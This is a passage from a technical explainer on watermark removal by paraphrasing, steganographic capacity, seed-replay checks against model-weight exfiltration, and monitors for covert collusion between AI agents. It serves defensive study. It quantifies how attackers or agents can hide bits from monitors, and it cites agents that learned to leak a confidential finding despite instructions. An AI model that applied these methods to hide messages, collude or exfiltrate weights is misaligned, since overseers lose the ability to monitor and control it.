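| 0.7 | 2 times | 98 | 210 |
| 0.3 | 11 times | 533 | 1,110 |
| 0.1 | 100 times | 4,800 | 9,700 |

These are lengths after paraphrasing. A paraphraser who also shortens the text makes detection harder still.

### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues expected paraphrasing to delay detection but not prevent it, because people who reword a text tend to reuse some of its phrases and long words. They asked 14 graduate students to remove a green-list watermark from a chatbot's answers while keeping the meaning and length, and offered gift certificates for the best work. On average, the detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the z formula, this means about 32% of the tokens were green, compared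 with 25% by chance.

Machine paraphrasers removed less of the watermark than the students did. After rewriting by GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, the AUROC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, cutting 1,000-token passages to about 300 tokens.

Newer tests are much less encouraging. *VOW* repeated the GPT-3.5 test with the same paraphrasing setup but a different model writing the text, and got lower AUROC values for green lists than the 2023 study had reported. Its own green-list scheme caught fewer than 10% of the texts paraphrased by either GPT-3.5 or a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, even at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Swapping 30% of the eligible words for synonyms did much less damage, and most schemes still caught over 85% of texts that were long enough. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained a green-list preference into model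 weights. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the text, their test caught 35% of marked texts from one model and 57% from another.

In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) compared 14 watermarks on 500 news-style documents, using three small models. The table shows the share of marked texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate for four of the watermarks, on text from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Watermark | Unedited | Reworded sentence by sentence | Rewritten by Dipper | Rewritten by Qwen3.8-27B |
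|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 80.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 59.2% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| Gumbel sampling | 99.8% | 62.4% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| SemField | 97.2% | 93.0% | 87.6% | 71.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B was told to rewrite the whole document and avoid the original words where possible. After this rewrite, the green list's AUROC was still 0.76, but the test caught only about one marked text in ten. The high AUROC values in the 2023 study are therefore weak evidence of detection at a strict threshold. The study's figure of 800 tokens is also specific to the writers and model it used. A present-day rewriter may leave a much smaller share of the evidence, and few documents are long enough to make up for that.

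### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

SemField survives paraphrasing better because it marks meanings instead of words. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The secret key defines a random direction in the space of embeddings. For each new sentence, the model drafts 64 candidates, and the program keeps the one that best aligns the text so far with the secret direction. The detector adds up the embeddings of all the sentences and measures how well the total aligns with that direction.

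A paraphrased sentence keeps roughly the same embedding. On text from OPT-1.3B, the full rewrite lowered the average score from 4.42 to 3.09, about 70% of its original value. Reordering the sentences has no effect because the total stays the same. Even when 80% of the sentences were deleted at random, the test detected at least 72% of marked texts.

*PASA* (2026) also ties its shared random numbers to the text's meaning. After Dipper paraphrased the text, PASA's signal remained easier to detect at low false-positive rates than the signals from token-based schemes, which degraded sharply.

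Hiding a signal in the choice of whole sentences lowers the number of bits a text can carry and takes more computation. Choosing each sentence from 64 drafts conveys at most 6 bits per sentence, and the program throws away the other 63 drafts.

### Paying for robustness with payload

A similar trade-off applies to secret messages. Suppose each position in a text carries one bit, an editor leaves a share r of the positions intact, and the rest become coin flips. Bob reads each bit correctly with probability (1 + r)/2. If e is his error rate, the most that any code can deliver per position is

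1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At r = 0.3, the limit is 0.066 bits per position, so Alice needs at least 15 positions for every bit of her message. For small r, the limit is about 0.72r², so it scales with the square of r, as in the watermark's dilution. If Bob also knew which positions had survived, the limit would be 0.3 bits per position, so a code that lets him locate the damage helps a great deal.

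Even repeating each message bit many times doesn't protect a message hidden with an ordinary language model, because changing one token alters the probabilities at every later position. In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid a message with Discop, repeating every bit 20 times. After they replaced 10% of the tokens, inserted three and deleted three, the receiver recovered only 2.55% of the message.

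STEAD avoids the problem by using a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills in several positions at each step. The model chooses the tokens in each step independently, so changing one doesn't affect the probabilities of the others in that step. Alice puts the same bits into all the positions filled in a step, and Bob decodes them by majority vote.

Suppose one step fills three positions and each carries a 1. If an editor changes one of the three words, Bob still reads at least two 1s. He then uses the recovered bit and the shared key to work out the original word, and restores it before decoding the next step. He can also recognise some substitutes because no message could have produced them. If the editor added or removed words, Bob searches the neighbouring positions for a token that fits.

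Alice uses a step only if it fills at least three positions and no token at any of them has a probability above 50%. Each position has its own random number from the key, and the message only shifts that number, so the model's probabilities don't change.

### What STEAD can carry

Qi and colleagues compared STEAD with PSARS, a robust scheme from 2025 for senders and receivers with unequal computing resources. The top-p setting limits the model to its most likely tokens. At 0.90, it keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

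| Scheme | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Entropy per token | Share of entropy used | Tokens for a 128-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAD, top-p 1.00 | 84.1 | 7.78 bits | 1.1% | 1,520 |
| STEAD, top-p 0.90 | 33.2 | 4.20 bits | 0.8% | 3,850 |
| PSARS, top-p 1.00 | 13.8 | 3.48 bits | 0.4% | 9,270 |

At top-p 1.00, STEAD carries six times as many bits as PSARS, partly because its model is less predictable. As a share of entropy, it carries two to three times as much. Both schemes leave about 99% of the available entropy unused. By comparison, list decoding needs about 80 tokens for the same message on a Qwen2 model, but it has no protection against edits.

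In the test that Discop failed, STEAD recovered 83% of the bits. It also recovered more than 80% when an editor replaced 10% of the words with synonyms. To deliver the whole message, Alice would have to add more error correction, which would lower the rate further.

The proven guarantee is far narrower than these results. STEAD's smallest groups of positions contain three tokens, so in a 512-token text the proof covers only one changed token. A full paraphrase also alters a text much more than the scattered edits in these tests.

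### Pseudorandom codes under heavy editing

In theory, the pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn can withstand far more damage. If the text is long enough, their watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half and random deletions at any fixed rate below one. At a substitution rate of one half, each bit is as likely to be wrong as right, so the watermark can't be detected. Christ and Gunn also describe a way to send secret messages that tolerates a fixed rate of substitutions, and the amount of hidden data grows in proportion to the length of the text.

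Detecting this watermark after paraphrasing takes a lot of text, because each of the detector's parity checks depends on several positions at once. If editing leaves a share r of the match between text and codeword at each position, a check on t positions keeps only rᵗ of its evidence, and the number of checks needed rises by a factor of 1/r²ᵗ. At r = 0.3, this factor is about 1,400 for checks on three positions and about 29 billion for checks on ten. A green-list watermark needs only 11 times as much text for the same loss, so hiding the watermark from outsiders makes it much more fragile in practice.

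### Why a determined editor can remove any watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which nobody with realistic computing power can remove without a clear loss of quality. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if an editor can judge the quality of a text and can make small random changes that often preserve that quality.

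A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, since otherwise it would often flag good answers that came from elsewhere. An editor trying to remove the mark makes small changes one at a time and rejects any that lowers the quality. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from the good answers, so it is unlikely to carry the mark. The editor doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

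The text has to keep its quality, but its meaning can change. For example, a student hiding the use of AI needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. The argument therefore also applies to watermarks in the meaning of sentences.

The second assumption is easier to dispute. It requires that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into most of the others, but two working programs may have no working version between them. In the extreme case where a question has only one acceptable answer, an editor can't change the answer without making it unacceptable, but there is also no way to hide a watermark in it.

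Zhang and colleagues tested the method on news text from Llama-2-7B with three watermarks. The average z-scores fell to between 18% and 26% of their original values. By the 1/r² rule, a detector would need 15 to 32 times as much text to recover the original scores. In GPT-4's comparisons, the originals rated slightly better, by an average of less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this average covers only the texts from which the method had removed the watermark. Quality is also easier to preserve in news continuation, because many different stories can follow the same opening.

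### Rewriting as a defence

The same argument applies to covert messages. A monitor can rewrite every message, including a model's written reasoning, before passing it on. If the final text no longer depends on which good answer the editor started from, it contains nothing that Alice hid in that answer. The monitor doesn't have to detect anything first, so this works even against steganography that no test can detect.

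While rewriting messages, a monitor could also add its own watermark, as Fernandez and colleagues did, to mark the ones it has already processed. Paraphrasing is a weaker defence for code, which leaves little freedom in wording.

However, a monitor that rewrites messages usually has to preserve their meaning as well as their quality. If an AI agent reports a fault in pump 3, an equally well-written report about pump 5 is useless. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) warn in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that changing the meaning can disrupt the agents' task, and that a monitor would need detailed knowledge of the task to make such changes safely. Rewriting also delays every message.

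### What an ideal paraphrase leaves

If the monitor's paraphrase must keep the meaning, Alice can hide her message in the meaning itself. Suppose someone asks her to recommend a restaurant and eight would suit equally well. Her choice can convey 3 bits, and a faithful paraphrase will preserve them because it must name the same restaurant.

Motwani and colleagues prove that the hidden capacity left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of a text instead of its exact words. Let p(c) be the combined probability of all texts with meaning c. The semantic entropy is then

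H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The total entropy of a text is the entropy of its meaning, H(C), plus the entropy of its wording given that meaning. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and chooses new words without regard to the old ones. Bob can therefore learn about the hidden message only from the meaning, which gives him at most H(C) bits.

If the restaurant reply has 100 tokens with 1 bit of entropy each, it can hold 100 bits. Paraphrasing removes the 97 bits in the wording and leaves 3. Alice then needs 43 such replies to send a 128-bit message, instead of two.

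Some tasks allow a much larger hidden signal. For example, a list of ten errands can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, which is enough to encode 21.8 bits. The monitor could remove this signal by shuffling the list, but the order may matter for reasons that only the sender knows.

A monitor can do more than paraphrase when the task needs only a few different messages. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, studied a model that read incident reports and sent each to one of 16 destinations. Its free-text messages could be made to reveal a private bit from the report. Replacing each message with a standard form that named only the destination left the receiver's decisions unchanged and limited the leak to 0.028 bits, even if sender and receiver shared a key. Each incident had one correct destination, so the sender could signal only by choosing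 a wrong one. The 0.028-bit limit is twice the routing error rate of 1.4%. A standard form can't replace a report or plan whose useful content the monitor doesn't know in advance.

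## Detecting stolen model weights in a chatbot's replies

Unlike the warden in the prisoners' problem, a company that runs a chatbot can rerun its model with the same random numbers and see which tokens an uncompromised server would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers needed to run a copy of it.

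In this scenario, an attacker has taken over the inference server, the machine that runs the model. The attacker can read the weights and change every outgoing reply. An accomplice with an ordinary account sends prompts and collects the stolen weights from the replies.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are very large files, so capping outgoing data can make them slow to steal. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted such limits. They put the volume of a chatbot's replies, which still have to be sent to users, at around 1 terabyte (TB) of tokens a day.

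### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the number of days as

T = M / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of those bits that can hold stolen data.

In the paper's example, a model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, and each receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. If 10% of those bits can carry stolen data, the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size first shortens this to about 190 days but somewhat reduces the model's quality. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% each day, the theft succeeds about 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% with it.

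The 10% share is high for a chatbot. List decoding carried 0.67 bits per token on Llama 3, which is about 2% of the 32 bits in a four-character token. At that rate, even the compressed weights would take about 900 days to send.

Rinberg and colleagues say their defence extends the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, assuming "1000Gb" of traffic a day. By "Gb" they must mean gigabytes rather than the usual gigabits, because at 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day the theft would take eight days even without the defence. Gigabytes also match the 1 TB of daily text that they assume elsewhere.

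### Replaying a reply with the same seed

The defence has five steps:

1. The gateway between the users and the inference server logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample of the logged replies.
3. It runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply, which gives the next-token distribution at every position.
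4. It regenerates the sampler's random numbers from the seed and works out which token they select at each position.
5. It compares these tokens with the ones in the reply and scores any differences.

In step 3, the verification server uses the reply's own words as context. If it wrote a new reply instead, a single different token would change the context for everything after it and make the rest of the comparison useless. Reading a finished text is also faster than writing one, because the model can process all the positions at once.

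The score for samplers that use the Gumbel method is called Token-DiFR, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe it in detail. The sampler works as in the Gumbel watermark, except that its random numbers come from a seed instead of a key and the preceding tokens. It adds a random number g to the model's score ℓ for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + temperature × g

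Token-DiFR is the highest total minus the total of the token that appears in the reply. In the earlier choice between tea and coffee, the total for "coffee" is 1.06 higher, so a reply with "coffee" scores 0 at that position and a reply with "tea" scores 1.06.

Rinberg and colleagues convert this gap into the chance that rounding errors would have led an honest server to pick the token. That chance depends heavily on the size of the errors. If they shift each total by a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that an honest server would pick "tea" is about 3 in 100 trillion, but it rises to 23% if the standard deviation is 1. The threshold therefore has to be set using replies from a server known to be honest.

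### What remains once the seed is fixed

A sender who controls the random numbers can hide almost as many bits as the text has entropy. Checking the seed removes that control, because the seed and the model together determine every token, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The chosen token changes only when two candidates are nearly tied.

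Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the reply's token matched the replayed one. The middle column covers honest servers that ran the same serving software, vLLM, with different chips and configurations.

| Model | Matches with the right seed | Matches with a wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% to nearly 100% | 85% |

Honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B matched only 95% of the time when the server ran different software. The values in the wrong-seed column are high because chat models are so predictable that most tokens come out the same whatever the random numbers are.

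A monitor without the seed could check whether the reply's average surprisal is normal for the model, but an attacker can adjust the temperature until it is. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature this way for models running at reduced numerical precision, the surprisal test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR kept working. Replaying replies also catches ordinary faults, such as a bug that once kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

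### The 200-fold slowdown

Rinberg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, rather than simulating an attack. If the verifier would accept k tokens at a position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ k bits there.

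On Qwen3-30B, the likelihood score wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also used each token's rank in the model's own scores. They called a low-likelihood token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it was not. They counted a suspicious token as 3 bits of possible leakage and a dangerous one as a choice from the full vocabulary, about 16 bits.

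On Qwen3-30B, the attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked replies could carry, which slows the theft 200-fold. Unchecked replies appear to carry up to 16 bits per token, so 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token.

But a server that sent 16 bits per token would be writing random tokens, and any user would notice the gibberish. A careful attacker would hide the data in normal text. On Qwen3-30B, Karvonen and colleagues measured an average surprisal of 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, per token, which is roughly what such an attacker could use without a seed check. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, counting 16 bits per token:

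| What the attacker sends | Bits per token | Days to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens, no checks | 16 | 1 |
| Normal text, no seed check | 0.39 | 41 |
| Text that passes the seed check | at most 0.08 | at least 200 |

Against this attacker, the seed check slows the theft about fivefold. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different prompts, and 0.08 is an upper limit that a real attack might not reach. All three rows are for the case where every reply goes to an accomplice. If accomplices receive only 0.2% of the traffic, as in the example from Brown and colleagues, each theft takes 500 times as long.

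Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract, but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. The smaller figure is almost certainly the one they measured. Their graphs show the rate as the percentage of honest tokens flagged as dangerous, so the abstract probably omits a percent sign.

A later test supports this. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the same three categories to honest replies from Llama-3.2-3B. Their results imply that about 4 of 250 replies contained a dangerous token. If each of those replies contained only one, the rate was 4 in 52,367 tokens, or about 0.008%. A rate of 1% would have produced more than 500 dangerous tokens.

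### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues also prove limits on what any attacker can send, using a game like the one for steganography. The attacker receives a random seed and a random string of n bits that stands for the weights. The attacker then writes a reply, which the verifier either flags or lets through. If the reply gets through, the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from it. The attacker wins only if every bit is correct.

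The most general limit applies even if the accomplice knows the seed. If the verifier would accept S different replies, the attacker can use them to encode at most S different strings, so the probability of getting an n-bit string through is at most S/2ⁿ. At 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token reply can carry 40 bits, and the chance of getting a 128-bit string through is at most 1 in 2⁸⁸.

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but that limit is above 100% at any threshold strict enough to be useful, so the rate has to be measured.

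Two tighter limits apply if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Both are calculated for a simplified model in which 98% of positions allow only one token and the other 2% allow two. Under the first limit, an attacker who chooses freely at those two-token positions can send about 0.02 bits per token, so the 1 TB theft would take about 800 days. This limit holds only if each random number depends on the tokens already written and the server has too little time to search for replies with unusually many positions that allow two tokens.

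The other limit requires the server to commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next one. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as the stronger result, but their formula gives 0.86 bits per token, a far weaker limit. The formula treats a forced token as almost always conveying the wrong bit, but by chance it would convey the right one half the time. Correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits per token.

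All these limits depend on how often the attacker has a choice, and the attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues do not establish how much this would help.

### Adding up evidence without adding up false alarms

At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, an honest 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of containing a dangerous token. A monitor that raises the alarm at the first such token will eventually raise a false alarm on every honest server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that can run indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

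Mismatches in honest replies mostly happen where the two leading tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch where the gap between them is wide is more suspicious. For each of seven minimum gap sizes, starting from zero, the test records whether a reply contains at least one mismatch at a gap that wide or wider. It uses 125 honest replies to choose the gap sizes and another 125 to set an upper estimate, q, for each size, of how often an honest reply contains such a mismatch.

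For each gap size, the evidence starts at 1. After every reply, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The test sets the stake λ from earlier replies only, and sets it to zero unless the event has been happening more often than q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A reply with the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without it halves the evidence. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the event's frequency to 50%, the evidence grows by about 66% per reply and reaches 200 after about 11 replies.

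The alarm sounds when the average of the seven values reaches 200. As with the likelihood ratio in the sample-size rule, the chance that this ever happens on an honest server is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Another 0.5% allows for one of the estimates of q being too low.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on two kinds of attack. The first attacker doesn't know the seed and hides data wherever the model has several likely tokens. The second knows the seed and departs from the prescribed token only where the runner-up is almost tied with it. The table shows the highest rate they tried for the second attacker.

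| Model | Seed unknown: bits per token | Median replies before the alarm | Seed known: bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test caught every attack made without the seed and never raised a false alarm. Each percentage comes from 1,000 sequences of 250 replies, but all the sequences for a given setting draw on the same 250 replies, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent runs.

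The attacker who knew the seed did much better on the last two models, which are both mixture-of-experts models. About 1.7% of their honest tokens were mismatches, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, and more of their mismatches came at wide gaps. Small numerical differences may change which of a model's sub-networks handle a token, but four models are too few to show that this is the cause.

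At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 500 days at the traffic assumed above. But the 250 replies from Qwen3-30B contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to carry about 2,100 bits, the size of sixteen 128-bit passwords or encryption keys. The defence works for weights because they are so large, and it protects small secrets much less.

More calibration data might help. With 125 replies from honest servers, q is 5.6% even for an event that appears in none of them, so an attacker who causes the event less often than that is unlikely to be caught. With 12,500 replies, q would be about 0.06%. The extra data would help less with events that are also common on honest servers.

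For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule caught none of the attacks without the seed, because the attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which are classed as suspicious at worst. It also raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine scores, so this result shows only that one simple way of using their categories fails.

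The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay as they were during calibration. If users switch to a new kind of task, an honest server may produce more mismatches and cause false alarms. The server must also be known to be honest during calibration.

### What the verifier has to trust

Replaying every reply would take a lot of computation, but checking a sample is enough to catch a large leak. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, checking a random sample of 12,460 messages will find at least 100 that do, with 99% confidence. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages, so the sample is about 0.0025% of a day's traffic. The sample has to be unpredictable, or the attacker could hide data only in replies that won't be checked.

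The logs must be complete and accurate, and the attacker must not control the verification server. That server needs a copy of the weights, so it could become a target too. But it only has to send out its verdicts, so the company can limit its outgoing data very tightly. It can also run on slower, simpler and more isolated machines, because no user is waiting for it.

The attacker must also have no influence over the seeds. An attacker who can keep trying new seeds can generate about 1,000 honest replies and send the one that happens to encode the next 10 bits, and the replay would match that reply perfectly.

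Large hosted services may leave more room to hide data than the systems tested in the laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the replies as a tree. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines. They suggest that servers could reduce this variation by settling near-ties between tokens with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. They did not test the method on services that use a small model to draft tokens, which may allow more than one valid choice.

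The method checks only the words of a reply, so an attacker could still send data through the timing of messages. It also can't detect leaks that come from the model itself. If the model's probabilities favour words that encode a secret, an uncompromised server will output those words, and the replay will reproduce them exactly.

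## Monitoring messages between AI agents

Replaying a chatbot's replies requires the model, the prompt and the seed, but someone who monitors messages between AI agents often has only the messages. For example, an assistant on a user's phone may read the user's email and medical records and delegate routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. A monitor on the connection can read everything the assistant sends, but not the private records, because giving it access would itself disclose them.

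Pandey and colleagues used their incident-routing task to study what such a monitor can establish. In this task, the agent sends a message telling a receiving program which of the 16 destinations should handle an incident. The secret is one bit of the incident record's administrative details, which aren't needed for routing. The monitor is given far more information than a real one would have: how common each kind of record is, how an honest agent writes, how the receiver reacts and exactly how often the agent sends each message. The only information it lacks is which record led to each message.

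### Why an unchanged message distribution proves little

Suppose an incident has to go to the network team, and "Link down" and "Link failed" are equally good summaries. The private bit is 0 in half the records and 1 in the rest. One agent tosses a coin to choose the summary. Another writes "Link down" when the bit is 0 and "Link failed" when it is 1.

| Agent | Private bit | "Link down" | "Link failed" |
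|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin | Total | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the bit | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Follows the bit | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Follows the bit | Total | 50% | 50% |

The monitor sees only the totals, which are the same for both agents. Both route every incident correctly, but the second reveals the whole bit to anyone who knows the convention. Reading more messages doesn't help, because the divergence between the two agents' messages is zero and no evidence builds up, unlike in the schemes that the square root law covers. Watching the receiver doesn't help either, since its actions depend only on the messages.

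An auditor who could see the private bit beside each message would need only a few records to tell the two agents apart. Over ten records, the second agent's wording matches the bit every time, while the first agent's wording has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. But if the sender and receiver share a key, they can use it to disguise the bit so that even this auditor finds no connection between the bit and the wording.

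Pandey and colleagues prove a general version for a single message. Given the message distribution for each destination, the leakage can be anything from zero up to a maximum that depends on how much the messages and the private details vary. In the example, the range is 0 to 1 bit. The distribution determines the leakage only if, for each destination, either the message or the rest of the record is always the same.

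When agents exchange several messages, the whole sequence has to look normal. If the same secret applies to ten network incidents in a row, the second agent writes the same summary ten times, whereas ten fair coin flips would all match only once in 512 cases. An agent could avoid this repetition by signalling the secret once and behaving normally afterwards.

### An agent that chooses among its own answers

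Pandey and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using 64 invented incident records. The model had to name the type of fault and its severity and add a one-sentence summary, without mentioning the administrative details. The leaking version generated 16 ordinary answers to each record and sent one that conveyed the private bit under a public rule. The honest version could therefore also have written any message the leaking version sent.

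The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Each of the 16 answers had roughly an even chance of conveying the right bit, so the chance that none did was about 1 in 65,000. The leaking agent routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest one. The difference could be due to chance, and a second honest run scored 98.69%.

A more careful agent kept the distribution of messages for each destination almost unchanged. It conveyed the bit in 97.72% of rounds and routed 98.95% of incidents correctly. It sometimes had to send the wrong bit because honest messages didn't split exactly evenly under the public rule. If 54% of honest messages to a destination read as 1 but only 50% of the records have a bit of 1, an agent that keeps that 54% share must send the wrong bit at least 4% of the time.

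The table shows how well different monitors separated each leaking agent from the honest one, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the monitor uses | Messages per test | Agent that selects answers | Agent that preserves the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Surprisal | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
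| The selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The public rule and the true bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Telling the monitor the correct destination of each incident made no difference. The 0.540 is consistent with chance (95% interval 0.45 to 0.63). The 0.972 makes the monitor look better than it would be in use. At a threshold set in advance, the monitor caught 36 of 64 groups of messages from the selecting agent and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest groups.

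The selecting agent left a trace because the honest agent, despite its instructions, revealed at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of its messages. For example, if a mention of the night shift makes a bit of 1 likely, the honest agent's messages that mention it read as 0 about as often as they read as 1. The selecting agent rarely sends the ones that read as 0, and a monitor that has the rule can detect the shortage.

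Pandey and colleagues prove that, when the bit is balanced, the size of this trace almost exactly equals how strongly honest messages depend on the bit. They measured the trace as a total variation distance of 0.189, which limits any single-message monitor to an AUROC of 0.671. A leaking agent is therefore harder to detect when honest messages reveal less about the bit. If honest messages depended on the bit half as strongly, the monitor would need about four times as many messages, and if they did not depend on it at all, the monitor could not detect the selection.

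In this experiment, software around the model chose which answer to send. Agents can also develop such signals themselves. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of agents learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, although their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message.

### Forwarding only what the task needs

Pandey and colleagues put messages into a standard form by placing a trusted program between the two agents. The program reads each message as the receiver would, then forwards only the type of fault and the severity in a fixed wording. It can send only 17 messages, one for each destination and one for messages it can't read. The receiver made the same decisions, including the wrong ones, but the public rule recovered the private bit only 49.95% of the time.

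A different rule might do better, so they also derived a limit that applies to every possible rule. To be cautious, suppose that the receiver already knows the correct destination and that, for each destination, the private bit is 0 as often as 1.

The agent can now signal only by choosing a wrong destination. Suppose it misroutes a share e of the incidents for one destination. It reveals the most if it makes all these mistakes when the bit is, say, 1. A wrong destination then gives away the bit completely, and a correct one makes a 1 slightly less likely, with probability

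x = (1/2 − e) / (1 − e)

Before the message, the receiver is missing one bit of information. Afterwards it is still missing H(x) bits in the share 1 − e of cases that the agent routed correctly, where H is the entropy of a two-way choice. The leak is therefore

f(e) = 1 − (1 − e) × H(x)

This is 0 at e = 0 and 1 at e = 1/2. Between these points the curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line 2e that joins them. Above e = 1/2 the limit of 2e still holds, because it exceeds 1 bit and at most 1 bit can leak. The average leak over all destinations is therefore at most twice the overall routing-error rate.

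The selecting agent misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.4%, so the limit is 0.028 bits per message. If it spread its mistakes evenly over the destinations, f(e) would give only about 0.014 bits. If all 115 mistakes were on incidents meant for one of the 16 equally common destinations, and occurred only when the bit was 1, the leak would be about 0.017 bits. More than a fifth of that destination's incidents would be sent elsewhere, which its staff would probably notice.

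A shared key does not raise the limit, because the key is independent of the record and the same argument holds for each value of the key. But the limit applies only to a single balanced bit. An agent with a longer secret could also signal through its choice of wrong destination, and the general limit at this error rate is 0.163 bits per message. At that rate, a 128-bit password would take at least about 790 messages.

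The limit also depends on the agent's error rate. If the agent deliberately misrouted 10% of incidents, the limit would be 0.2 bits per message. The operator therefore has to check the routing independently, rather than rely on an error rate measured when the agent was behaving well.

The standard form removes the summary sentence and anything else its designers did not anticipate. The agent can't add that two incidents seem to have the same cause or that the record contradicts itself, and it can't explain anything to the receiver. This doesn't matter when the receiver only sorts incidents. Reports and plans need free text, however, and even a paraphrase of that text may carry a hidden signal.

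### Looking for collusion in groups of agents

Where agents need free-form messages, a monitor can look for patterns across a whole group. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers agents from competing companies that bid for contracts on a shared platform. Some of them may secretly agree who should win each round. With eight bidders, naming the winner takes only three bits, and every bid can look reasonable. The platform can't inspect the companies' models, so Ghanem's proposed detector works from the agents' visible behaviour. It combines five kinds of evidence:

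- whether an agent's messages predict the outcome across repeated runs
- whether that link disappears when the detector shuffles the agents' identities
- whether word frequencies differ from those of normal messages
- whether the timing and rate of the agents' actions are unusual
- whether the order or content of their tool calls is unusual

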